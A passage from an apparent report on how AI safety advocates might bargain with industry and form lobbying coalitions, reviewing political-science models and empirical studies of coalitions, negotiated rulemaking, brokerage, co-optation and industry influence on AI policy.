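Legislators who cannot judge an AI bill themselves can look at who supports it. A trade association usually opposes costly rules, and a safety group usually opposes weak ones. If both support an audit clause, it is probably neither too costly nor too weak. Support from only one of them would be evidence against only one of those problems. Several political scientists have treated such a coalition as a costly signal, meaning one that is credible because the groups would not have made concessions for a poor policy.

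In *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, Dodyk (2024) questions the assumption that a coalition passes on more information than its members would separately. In the model, two groups on the same side of an issue want somewhat different policies. Each can pay for a study of a proposal's quality and either show the result to a policymaker or hide it. If they form a coalition, they have to back the same proposal, but they can decide together which results to show. The policymaker cares only about quality and compares the proposal with an alternative, such as the existing law.

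In the example behind the paper's diagrams, a proposal starts with a 25% chance of being good, and one favorable study raises that to 60%. Two favorable studies therefore raise it to about 87%. But if the policymaker knows only that at least one of two studies was favorable, the chance is about 51%.

If the policymaker has a strong alternative and needs to be, say, 80% sure of a proposal, the groups must show two favorable studies of it. Forming a coalition then pools what the groups know, and everyone gains. If the alternative is weak and 50% is enough, a coalition can commission a second study when the first disappoints and show only the favorable one. The policymaker cannot tell whether the coalition hid a bad result or never paid for a second study. With these numbers, the joint proposal passes about 45% of the time, compared with at most 30% for either group's proposal if they lobby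 separately, but the policies that pass are worse on average. Separate lobbying would have forced each group to show its evidence to beat the other.

This kind of coalition also requires more compromise than one where a single group does all the research, because the proposal must appeal to both groups enough that they will pay for studies. A heavily compromised joint proposal can therefore be a sign of low quality. This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the policymaker doesn't care which side a policy favors. Still, it gives legislators a reason to ask what a coalition has left out.

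Agreement is weakest as a signal when the partners give up nothing to reach it. In the invented joint letter, both sides ask for public money for biological-weapons tests, which shows that both want the money but not whether the association could accept audits. A shared funder also weakens the signal, because the groups may be less independent than their names suggest. A side payment weakens it too, since an association that endorses audits in return for a bar on state laws shows that it values the whole package, not that audits are workable. The endorsement is more informative if the association gives up something its members wanted and gets nothing for it elsewhere in the bill.

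### Bootleggers and Baptists

A business may also support a strict rule because the rule increases its profits. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named this pattern after laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that the government might abolish costly rules. Moral campaigners and businesses can support the same rule without negotiating or even liking each other. The campaigners supply the public argument, and the businesses have money and a financial reason to spend it.

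The business usually cares about the details of a rule. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would not have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, only on selling. The worst case he gives from the 1970s is a 1977 American clean-air law. It made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal, and electricity customers paid for the equipment. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of a cleaner product.

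Yandle looks for such bargains in rules that prescribe a particular technology or treat existing producers more gently than new ones. Anthropic's framework exempts start-ups, so it doesn't look very suspicious by the second test. A clause requiring the specific testing methods one company already used would be more suspicious. However, Yandle mostly infers motives from who gained, and a company can profit from a rule that is also good policy.

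Such a partner can help advocates keep the rules they win. Yandle argues that rules born of a hard-won political exchange are difficult to undo, since the winners will defend them. A firm that sells AI audits would have a reason to oppose repeal of an audit requirement long after newspapers had lost interest. But a partner's profit protects the advocates' distinctive goals only if it depends on them. The audit firm would have no reason to defend an agency's power to block models, and it might prefer frequent, profitable audits to strict ones.

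### Whether the opponent keeps the bargain

A trade association can win a concession by promising to drop its opposition to a bill, then campaign against the bill anyway. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes it among states, which may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may later have a reason to break it. American courts enforce statutes but would not enforce a lobbyist's promise to stay quiet. Even a sincere association may fail to control its members, some of whom fund their own super PACs.

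*Lobbying, Inside and Out* (Wolton 2016) models opponents who can first try to shape a bill and then spend money to stop it. In this model, a concession works if it leaves the opponent with no reason to fight, so no promise is needed. Suppose policy is measured on a scale where the opponent wants 0, and a public campaign would halve the bill's chance of passing but cost the opponent the equivalent of 20 points. On average, the campaign would save the opponent half the bill's distance from 0. The opponent would fight a bill at 50, because the campaign would save it 25 points, but not a bill at 40, where it would save only 20. Weakening the bill from 70 to 50 would therefore not prevent the campaign.

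Conceding can also be the wrong response to a strong opponent. If the campaign cost the opponent only 10 points, the sponsor would have to weaken the bill to 20 to prevent it. A sponsor who wants 100 and would lose 15 points defending the bill would do better to fight for the full version, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35. Weak opponents gain by pretending to be strong, so a threat to kill a bill is poor evidence that the opponent would pay for the campaign.

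Reputation gives advocates some protection against an opponent that proposes a compromise and then fights it. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos, 2025) assumes that no group will do this, because it could damage the group's credibility with its own members. The assumption is plausible for a trade association that has publicly endorsed a text, but less so for one that has only gone "neutral" in private. Advocates can ask for a public endorsement before they change the bill. They can also make the clauses depend on one another, so that the bar on state laws ends if Congress repeals the safety duties or a court strikes them down.

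Powell's work also covers bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding them makes the adversary stronger and leads to further demands. Preemption is such a concession, because the states' freedom to legislate is what makes the advocates' fallback tolerable. If the safety duties expired after five years but the bar on state laws did not, the advocates' fallback would be worth 5 instead of 20 when talks resumed. Even if industry's fallback were still 30, an even split of the gains from a deal would give the advocates 37.5 instead of 45, and industry's fallback would probably have improved as well.

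### Predictions for the evidence

If these models describe AI politics reasonably well, the record should show the following:

1. Industry offers stronger federal duties when strict state laws are spreading, and weaker ones once the threat of such laws recedes.
2. Final laws stay closer to the draft they started from than the balance of votes would suggest, especially when legislators dislike the fallback.
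3. Small concessions rarely stop an opponent's campaign. Opposition falls when the remaining bill is no longer worth the cost of fighting.
4. Coalitions of unlike groups win more often where legislators are hard to persuade. If Dodyk is right, some of their wins elsewhere will be heavily compromised laws of doubtful quality.
5. When a law comes up for cuts or repeal, the clauses that earn a business partner money survive better than those that only the advocates wanted.
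6. Deals that give up state authority permanently in return for temporary or easily repealed duties get worse for advocates over time.

A high success rate among the bills a group sponsored would not settle any of these questions. In Bos's model, groups put forward proposals only when they expect to win, so their bills pass more often even though sponsorship itself persuades nobody. Success rates for compromises have the same problem, because a group may bargain mainly over bills that were already close to passing, or only over those in serious trouble.

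## Statistical studies of coalitions and policy wins

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) picked disputes at random, which avoids judging groups only by the bills they chose to back. They drew organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

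### How often policy changes

On most of the issues nothing happened.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Existing policy usually survived even though its defenders were outnumbered. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008) counted 81 sides defending existing policy and 133 trying to change it, treating everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together.

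PPI, a Washington think tank, objected that change on 40% of issues is an astonishing success rate, given how hard it is to get anything done there. But the 40% figure doesn't measure how many advocates got what they wanted. On 22 issues, several sides wanted change and worked against one another, so a new law could disappoint some of them as much as no law would have.

AI safety groups seek to change the status quo when they ask Congress to require audits or create a power to block models, and they defend it when industry asks Congress to override state laws. Defenders usually win, so the base rate favors safety groups only in the second fight. If they accept a package that combines federal safety duties with preemption of state laws, they help industry overcome the resistance to change that usually defeats such proposals, so they should expect a lot in return.

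The figures also help in judging whether to wait for a better offer. Of the 68 issues with no change after two years, policy changed significantly on ten, or about 15%, in the next two. In the earlier bargaining example, refusing the current offer made sense only if the advocates had at least a 62.5% chance of getting the later deal. An issue on which industry is already offering terms is more active than most of those 68, many of which got little attention from Congress, so its chances are probably better than 15%. But they would have to be about four times as high to justify waiting, and some of the ten changes may have gone against the people who were waiting.

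Only 13 of the 40 changes after four years were modest, and these tended to come out of negotiation. In one of them, health professionals who wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for newborns got 22 federal grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. A supporter called this a first round and hoped for more money in the second. The counts do not include how many of the 58 stalemates involved a compromise that one side offered and the other refused, so they are not proof that modest proposals fail more often than bold ones.

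The number of advocates on a side was only weakly correlated with its success, at 0.09 after two years and 0.10 after four, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Resources mattered somewhat more when Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's with its opponents'. A side that wanted change had an estimated 17% chance of getting some within two years if it was at the 20th percentile on this comparison, and a 32% chance if it was at the 80th. This effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

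The White House had a much larger effect. Existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the Trump administration has backed preemption, so safety groups are less likely to succeed in defending existing policy than the general base rate suggests.

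The type of ally may matter more than the number. Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it opposed labor unions. Where it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won nine and lost seven. The mixed alliances did better than the unions, but the comparison covers very few issues, and the two sets of issues differ. Environmentalists and car manufacturers both wanted less sulphur in petrol, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted amount by 90% despite oil refiners' objections. A new report had shown that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions far more than redesigning car engines would, which the refiners struggled to dispute.

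### Does a varied membership help?

If the size of a coalition adds little, its diversity might add more, since legislators may take agreement among unlike groups as evidence that a proposal is sound or widely popular. The results depend on the issue and on who makes the decision.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions whose members actively lobbied together on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured their success by preference attainment. Coalitions with more varied members were more successful on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little.

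Junk suggests two reasons why mixed coalitions do better on issues that many advocates are fighting over. Politicians worry more about the repercussions of a decision that lacks broad support, and the pressure pushes dissimilar partners to settle their differences and do their share of the work. When few people are watching, a mixed coalition still has to agree on a position but gains less from doing so. For AI, this would favor a broad alliance for a contested frontier safety bill and a narrow group of specialists for, say, the wording of an incident-report form.

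Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017) compared the variety of industries, causes and social identities among a bill's supporters with the variety among its opponents. The version published in 2020 covered more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up bills with diverse supporters. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones, and campaign contributions from the groups' political action committees made no detectable difference. Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, or the two chambers. Lorenz summarised the study for general readers in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*.

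More organisations opposed the 2017 tax cut than supported it, but its supporters represented a wider range of interests, and it passed. One bill is not enough to show that this wider range was the reason, especially since tax cuts were a long-standing Republican priority and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

Lorenz's data came from MapLight, a non-profit that recorded interest groups' public positions. MapLight covered only about a fifth of the bills introduced and tended to choose prominent ones. If Junk is right, variety helps most on prominent bills, so Lorenz's result may not hold for obscure legislation. A bill that a committee considers may also still fail to pass.

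In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin and also found that lobbying strongly predicted which bills got out of committee, though it did not win committee members' votes. It predicted outcomes best when it opposed a bill.

The last result is perhaps the most useful for a safety group deciding whom to court, because it suggests that persuading one serious opponent to stop fighting could help more than recruiting another ally. It does not show that a concession would bring this benefit, since opponents may lobby hardest against bills that were already vulnerable.

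Federal agencies may respond differently from elected politicians. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone can send comments, and groups often sign them jointly. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different types of organizations, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger, richer, or working on rules that attracted little attention.

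Junk and Dwidar disagree about issues that get little public attention, probably because they studied different officials. A civil servant drafting an obscure rule may want practical knowledge from several kinds of organisation, while a politician mainly wants to know who will be angry. A safety group might therefore bring engineers, auditors and insurers to a technical consultation, and worry less about finding a Republican and a Democratic partner.

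Bipartisan membership may still have benefits inside a coalition. For *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2017) interviewed congressional staff and representatives of groups and coalitions working on American health policy. They found that groups put more effort into coalitions whose members had ties to both parties. But more effort does not necessarily mean more influence, and groups may work harder for a coalition because they already expect it to win.

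Other research on rulemaking is mixed. In 2012 Nelson and Yackee found a positive link between coalitions and policy change in federal rules. But across more than 1,500 rules that the White House's budget office reviewed before they took effect, changes were more likely when only businesses lobbied, and not when only public interest groups did. This suggests that unity helps some groups more than others.

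### California's 33,176 bills

The largest set of bills comes from California, where committee staff analyse each bill at every important stage and list the organisations that have sent letters for or against it. A political scientist used these lists to build a record of 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018 and published the results in 2026. The main question was how groups representing racial minorities, which usually have little money, fare in lobbying. These groups took only 1% to 2% of the recorded positions.

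The researcher treated all the groups on the same side of a bill as a coalition and sorted them into 14 types, such as business, labor, professional and government. If *s* stands for each type's share of the coalition, then

diversity = 1 − (the sum of *s*² over all types)

A coalition of ten citizen groups scores 1 − 1² = 0. Replace five of them with businesses and three with unions, leaving two citizen groups, and the score becomes

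1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62

The formula measures how much a coalition's members vary in organisational type, not how much they disagree. Ten citizen groups score 0 even if half are religious conservatives and half are left-wing technology critics. A business that has always supported a bill adds as much variety as one that changed its mind. The alliance of grieving mothers, family-first conservatives and AI safety researchers described earlier might therefore get a fairly low score, even if legislators find it surprising.

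Coalition size and diversity were both associated with a better chance of passing. Each additional supporter above the average, after subtracting opponents, went with 1% to 3% higher odds of passing, where odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A one-point increase in diversity went with odds about 20% to 25% higher.

The effects are smaller than those percentages suggest. One point is the whole length of the diversity scale, and with 14 types no coalition can score above 0.93. For a bill with a 50% chance of passing (odds of 1 to 1), raising its coalition's diversity from 0 to 0.62 would increase that chance to about 53%. Adding ten supporters would increase it to between 52% and 57%. The data don't show which change would be easier to achieve, but neither would be enough to pass a bill that was far from passing.

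Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than one would expect from the separate effects of size and diversity. Perhaps partners with little in common find it harder to coordinate as their number grows, or a legislator who has heard from 80 varied organisations learns little from another 20.

Minority groups usually belonged to this sort of coalition, with an average of about 38 members and a diversity score of 0.79. Bills they supported passed about 66% of the time, about as often as bills that business supported. Once the researcher controlled for other factors, however, their presence in a coalition was associated with slightly lower odds of passage. Greater diversity helped their coalitions when they were small but had no detectable benefit when they were large. In the most detailed model, diversity made hardly any difference for coalitions of any size without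 a minority group, a much weaker result than the headline one.

To test whether a shared history could explain the difference, the researcher looked only at the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before. Among these, diversity was still associated with success, and the disadvantage for minority groups in large, diverse coalitions was no longer statistically significant. The researcher concluded that minority groups should build large, diverse coalitions with partners they have worked with before, and otherwise pursue either size or diversity.

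That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The estimated odds ratio in this smaller sample was 0.688, which still indicates a penalty, since 1 would mean none. With fewer bills, the researcher could no longer rule out chance, but that doesn't show that the penalty had disappeared. Of the remaining bills with minority-group support, 78% also had coalitions in the top third for diversity, which left few with less diverse coalitions for comparison.

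Two police-reform bills from the 2019–2020 session illustrate this. SB 731 failed with the support of 66 organisations of six types. AB 392 passed with the support of more than 200 organisations of eight types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice supported both, each time alongside a large union. It had taken the same side 27 times before with the union that backed AB 392, but only 13 times with the one that backed SB 731. Familiarity may have helped AB 392 pass, though the bill also had three times as many supporters.

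The result may apply to AI safety groups because many of their alliances are new. A child-safety organisation and a group worried about biological weapons may have been on the same side only once or twice. Working together on several smaller bills first could teach each what the other will refuse to trade away. But AI safety groups do not face the racial stereotypes that minority groups do, and they lack minority groups' long experience of building coalitions. Some also have far more money. The finding gives them a reason to try working with the same partners repeatedly, but it does not show how much they would gain.

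### Did the coalition cause the win?

Popular bills attract diverse supporters and also pass more often, which alone could produce most of these results. Suppose there are 200 bills, half of them popular. Popular bills pass 60% of the time and unpopular ones 20%, whoever supports them. Diverse coalitions form behind 80 of the popular bills and 20 of the unpopular ones. Then 52 of the 100 bills with diverse coalitions pass, compared with 28 of the other 100, even though the coalitions had no effect.

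Researchers try to separate a coalition's effect from other influences by comparing similar bills. The California models controlled for the year, the topic and the bill's author, including whether the author held a powerful position. They could not control for a bill's exact wording or what legislative leaders privately wanted, and the researcher declined to claim that coalitions caused the outcomes.

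Selection can also make coalitions look less effective than they are. Groups may look for unlikely allies because their bill is in trouble, so a coalition could help a great deal and still have a poor record. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found that groups are more likely to join forces on prominent, contentious issues. Most of the studies that tested whether weaker groups rely more on coalitions found that they do. Hard fights and weak members both lower the chance of winning, so comparing coalition members with groups that lobby alone could understate how much coalitions help.

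Lorenz argues that committee chairs have limited time and treat a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill could pass. If so, a diverse coalition does help a bill get a hearing, but only because diversity usually indicates support among many legislators. A safety group that collected a dozen assorted signatures without winning over legislators might gain little, particularly once chairs noticed the lack of support.

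Pritoni and colleagues found that some prominent studies report a positive relationship between joining a coalition and success, while others report a negative one. Their review was mainly about why groups form coalitions, so it left a systematic comparison of their success for later research. That comparison will be difficult because scholars don't agree on what a coalition is. In 59 of the 80 articles, it meant groups that coordinate their work. Twelve articles counted everyone on the same side, as the California study does, and six required a formal organisation. A safety group reading that coalitions win needs to know whether the winning groups worked together or only took the same position.

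More than half of the articles were statistical studies of many cases, and only nine were qualitative comparisons of a few. Most concerned the United States or the EU, with one article each on Canada and Australia. Researchers mainly tested explanations of who joins coalitions and when, such as how similar the groups are, how much money they have and how prominent the issue is. The review had no category for what a group gives up in policy when it joins.

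### A diverse coalition is not a bargain with opponents

These coalition studies compare the groups on one side of an issue, which may have agreed from the beginning, traded favors, or never spoken to each other. None of the studies measures what happens when a group makes a concession to an opponent. Their results are therefore relevant to the invented safety group's pact with the actors' union and the parents' organisation, but not to its concession to the trade association.

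A concession can even appear in the data as evidence that diverse coalitions win. Suppose the trade association moves from opposing the bill to supporting it after the blocking clause is removed. The number of supporters minus opponents rises by two, and the coalition gains a new type of member. If the bill then passes, a researcher with only the list of names will record a win for a larger and more diverse coalition, but not the loss of the clause.

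In May 2019 Shirley Weber, the sponsor of AB 392, softened the bill's limits on when police may use deadly force, and the main police organisations then dropped their opposition. The coalition's breadth, its members' past cooperation and Weber's concession could all have contributed to the result, but the dataset includes only the first two.

Passage is a particularly poor measure here. The California researcher counted a bill as successful if it passed both chambers, so SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have scored the same as SB 53, which became law a year later. Lorenz measured whether bills received committee consideration, which is even less informative about their content. Junk's measure is better because it records whether coalitions got the policy they preferred, but like other preference scores, it gives higher scores to groups that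 lower their aims.

Researchers could test this better by scoring a bill's drafts clause by clause, as described earlier, before and after each partner joined, and comparing bills whose sponsors made concessions with similar bills whose sponsors refused. The California analyses might make part of this possible, because staff update them as a bill moves through the legislature. Researchers would still need evidence about private offers, especially those that failed.

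### Negotiated rulemaking

American regulators have tried negotiated rulemaking, a procedure that involves bargaining with opponents. An agency brings together the parties that a planned rule would affect, such as companies, environmental groups and state governments, and asks them to agree on a text before it formally proposes the rule. Agreement usually means that no participant objects. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1990, and its supporters expected it to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits.

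In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces lawsuits, and found little support for either expectation. At the EPA, negotiated rules took almost as long to complete as other rules. Opponents challenged six of the agency's twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for comparable rules written in the ordinary way.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. He argued that some of the rules did not reflect a full agreement, that the comparison of times was misleading, and that several of the lawsuits were minor or came from organisations that had not joined the agreement. Because the count covers only twelve rules, reclassifying two or three lawsuits changes it substantially. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin also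 defended the procedure that year. They interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules and found that those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and its results.

Satisfaction is hard to interpret. Participants may have been pleased because they got more of what they wanted, or because after months of talks they wanted something more attainable. Neither the lawsuits nor the time taken to write a rule can show which reason is right. A rule that leaves out every demand industry dislikes could be quick to write and draw no challenge from industry, while an environmental group that lost its main aim might lack the money or the legal grounds to sue.

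The consequences of failed talks were also different from those in AI legislation. By the time an agency invites companies to negotiate, it usually already has the legal power to regulate them, and often a duty to do so. If talks fail, it can write the rule itself, which gives companies a reason to make concessions. A trade association negotiating over a federal AI bill can often expect Congress to pass nothing if talks fail. Unless state laws make that outcome unattractive, the association has less reason to concede anything than a company negotiating with the EPA did.

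## Surveys, interviews and experiments on working with opponents

Dealings between opponents are fairly common, though the coalition studies leave them out. In *The Logic of Brokerage*, Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 interest groups in Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden. Of these, 42% said they networked at least once a year with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own.

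### Who builds ties with opponents

Hanegraaff and colleagues interpret these contacts as brokerage, in which a group builds lasting ties with opponents to help settle conflicts and keep a place in policymaking. They argue that officials usually want a solution that keeps conflict within tolerable limits. A group that can talk to the other side makes this easier, so officials have a reason to consult it again. The group may get less than it wanted on one bill, but it stays involved in the next. In Denmark, a major green organisation and business associations took part together in a "green tripartite", which helped make it possible to tax farm emissions.

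Brokerage in this sense requires ongoing contact, such as monthly meetings between the staffs of the invented safety group and the trade association, even in years with no bill pending. A single joint letter about tests for biological weapons would mean only that the two had found a point of agreement.

Few of the groups in the survey had such frequent contact. The survey found that 58% never networked with opponents, 24% did so about once a year, 11% about once a quarter, under 6% monthly and 1% weekly.

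The researchers expected brokers to be groups that want regular influence inside government, and the answers supported this. Groups that prioritized lobbying or representing interests to officials networked with opponents more than groups with other priorities, such as providing services. Groups that put more of their lobbying into direct contact with policymakers and less into publicity also networked with opponents more. Groups active in many policy areas were more likely to be brokers too, perhaps because a concession in one area can earn goodwill in another. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for budgets and for how often a group worked with its allies. They also held among groups active in environmental policy, and in countries with strong and weak traditions of formal bargaining between employers and unions.

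Citizen groups were less likely than business groups to network with opponents. Hanegraaff and colleagues attribute this to reputation. They doubt that Amnesty International's members would accept ties with a weapons producer, whereas a union's members expect it to bargain with employers. Unions indeed did not differ detectably from business groups. But in a more direct test of the members' role, groups whose members had more say over policy positions were not significantly less likely to meet opponents, so members may not be what holds citizen groups back.

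The survey measured who meets opponents but not who wins, so a group that met its opponents every month and lost every clause would count as a broker, just like one that got most of what it wanted. Some groups may have met opponents only to gather information, and groups that tried to contact opponents but got no reply would have answered "never". Cause and effect could also run the other way, as the researchers acknowledge, because groups that officials already consult are likely to meet their opponents in the process.

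Adding a measure of success would introduce the same selection problems as in the coalition studies. In an earlier study of Italian groups, Pritoni found that groups that felt threatened by their rivals' influence were more likely to network with opponents, which could make brokerage look less effective than it is. In the seven-country survey, richer groups networked with opponents more, which could bias the result the other way.

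For AI safety groups, the survey is most useful for predicting who will take part in negotiations. An organisation that lobbies Congress directly on several issues fits the profile of a broker much better than one that campaigns in public for a single ban. If officials do reward brokers with access, the second kind of group gets less of it because it makes one clear demand. Hanegraaff and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why citizen groups get less access to some parts of government, but they leave the question to later research.

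### Lobbyists between members, legislators and rivals

Negotiators may also want something different from the people who pay them. Holyoke (2009), in *Interest Group Competition and Coalition Formation*, modelled a lobbyist who needs to represent members and please legislators, and who can either fight competing groups or join them. Fighting uses up money and staff time, while joining brings in the competitors' resources but usually means taking a position that the members did not choose.

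Suppose the safety group's supporters want a law at 90 on the 0-to-100 scale. The committee chair wants 50, and the trade association will endorse a bill at 45 but campaign against anything stricter. If the group's lobbyist insists on 90, the supporters are satisfied, but the chair is annoyed and the lobbyist has to pay for a fight. Accepting 45 keeps the chair's goodwill and gains a powerful partner. The main drawback is that the supporters will be angry, but only if they find out and understand what the lobbyist gave away.

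Holyoke tested the model by interviewing lobbyists on six issues that Congress took up between 1999 and 2002. Group members had limited power to hold their lobbyists to a position. Pressure from legislators and competing groups mattered more, and pushed lobbyists into jointly supporting positions that differed from what those members wanted.

Six issues is a small sample, and interviews depend on what lobbyists will admit, so Holyoke (2022), in *Strategic Lobbying and the Pressure to Compromise Member Interests*, used MapLight's records of the positions lobbyists took on bills in Congress over about a decade. Lobbyists again sometimes took positions at odds with their members' interests under pressure from legislators and other lobbyists, and the president could have the same effect. Advocacy groups with active memberships were able to restrain their lobbyists.

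Holyoke opens with a case from the 2021 Covid relief bill. The American Federation of Teachers had long opposed federal money for private schools, but the union's members read in *The New York Times* that their leaders had advocated it for private schools in New York City, apparently under pressure from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The members learned this from a newspaper because, as in most groups, they relied on their own lobbyists to report what the lobbyists were doing. Holyoke also cites research by Kersh on health policy, in which lobbyists often changed their positions to suit lawmakers and consulted their clients little or not at all.

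Active members restrained lobbyists in Congress, but members' influence made no detectable difference to brokerage in Europe. These results are compatible because talking to an opponent doesn't commit a group to anything, and members may not know or mind that it happens, while a public position on a bill is easier to notice and harder to explain away.

Neither of Holyoke's studies shows that the lobbyists made bad bargains. A lobbyist who moves from 90 to 45 may have secured a law that members would prefer to no law if they knew the alternatives. Records of positions do not include what a lobbyist received in return or whether the bill would have passed anyway. The studies do give supporters reason to doubt a lobbyist who says a concession was unavoidable, because the lobbyist has to keep working with the legislators who asked for it.

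The risk could be higher in AI safety, where several of the main groups depend on a few large donors and have no mass membership to restrain their staff. Donors can restrain staff only if they follow the details of a bill and want what the group says it wants. A group's board could also do so by agreeing in writing, before talks begin, which clauses the group's lobbyists may trade away.

### When access turns into co-optation

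A group that keeps conceding to stay in negotiations may end up with nothing except continued access. Researchers call this co-optation, which means giving up a challenge in exchange for access or recognition. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe it as absorbing challengers through practices that look cooperative but give them no new advantages. The challengers then stop looking independent and lose their legitimacy and political relevance.

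Co-optation can happen gradually and without anyone intending it. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied community mediation in the United States, a movement that arose in the late 1970s because its founders considered the courts expensive, slow and unresponsive. They wanted volunteers to help neighbours settle disputes under local control, and many advocates also hoped to advance social justice. Over the next quarter of a century, the movement built a working relationship with the court system it had set out to replace, and became steadily more like an institution. Coy and Hedeen divide its co-optation into four stages, each with several steps, and treat it as a matter of degree. A movement's members therefore face many separate decisions along the way, each of which may look reasonable.

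A safety group might go through something similar. Suppose the trade association invites it to join a permanent panel on AI audits. The association's members start calling their internal reviews "audits", using definitions the panel drafted. The panel pays for two of the group's staff. When a legislator proposes compulsory outside audits, the association replies that the panel is already dealing with the matter. Nobody has asked the group to drop its demand, but it keeps quiet because it does not want to lose its place on the panel.

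Concessions and meetings with opponents are poor signs of co-optation, because ordinary compromise involves them too. What the group received is a better sign. If it gave up an agency's power to block models in return for a legal requirement for outside audits, it has something it can enforce, whereas a seat on a panel gives it only a chance to obtain something later. Clause-by-clause scoring would count the audit requirement and give the seat zero.

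Another sign is that the group's own words come to mean something else. Burke and Bernstein define co-optation as opponents adopting parts of what a movement says while subverting its intent. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* quotes this definition in discussing gender equality work in Austrian universities, where feminists have often seen demands for deep change turn into specific programmes. An AI law could likewise require "independent evaluation" by an evaluator whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss.

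The group's freedom to object matters too. A group that has only compromised can campaign for the missing clause the following year, but a co-opted group has reasons not to, such as a grant, staff positions or a friendship with officials. It may eventually stop listing the clause among its aims, which outsiders can check by comparing its published demands before and after it gained access.

Holdo argues in *Power Games* that even elites who care only about keeping power may do better to cooperate with a group on conditions than to co-opt it, because cooperation gives them legitimacy and co-optation does not. An AI company that wants the public to trust its safety claims gains little from the endorsement of a group that everyone believes it controls. It has more reason to make real concessions to a critic who might walk out. This gives an independent group some bargaining power, but only over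 opponents that need legitimacy. A trade association that expects to defeat a bill with campaign money may not need it.

Activists also use "co-optation" to describe something other than lost policy. *The Inner Struggle* (2025) argues that activists' experience of co-optation includes moral judgements, such as whether they are acting as the kind of people they aspire to be. A safety researcher may regard any deal with a frontier developer as a betrayal, even if the resulting law is strong. That moral objection deserves an answer, but it isn't evidence that the deal failed.

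### Expert interviews on industry influence

Industry can also shape a bargain before anyone starts to negotiate. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They asked about regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy outcome against the public interest caused by industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes cases where a company helps write a good law or benefits from a bad law it did nothing to bring about.

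The experts most often brought up agenda-setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews. This is influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, including the standards and measurements that later rules are based on. Thirteen interviews included direct advocacy to legislators, ten included industry's influence on academic research, and nine included industry's control over information that the government lacks. The experts worried mainly about ending up with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

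If the experts were right about agenda-setting, some of what a safety group gives up never appears in the record of a negotiation. Suppose companies have already persuaded officials that "testing" means running a model through a fixed set of questions. The group may then win a compulsory testing clause, count it as a success, and find that the law requires only what developers were already doing. Wei and colleagues also list influence over private auditors and standards bodies among the ways industry can affect policy, so a clause can weaken after it passes. Their examples of captured outcomes include a poor federal policy that preempts state policies.

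These are experts' perceptions, and the number of interviews in which a subject came up does not measure how much difference it made. The interviews did not include company lobbyists, who might have described the same meetings as technical advice. Wei and colleagues noted that the number of lobbyists working on AI had risen by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them, but the interviews predate the AI industry's large super PACs. Experts would probably give campaign money more prominence today.

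### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

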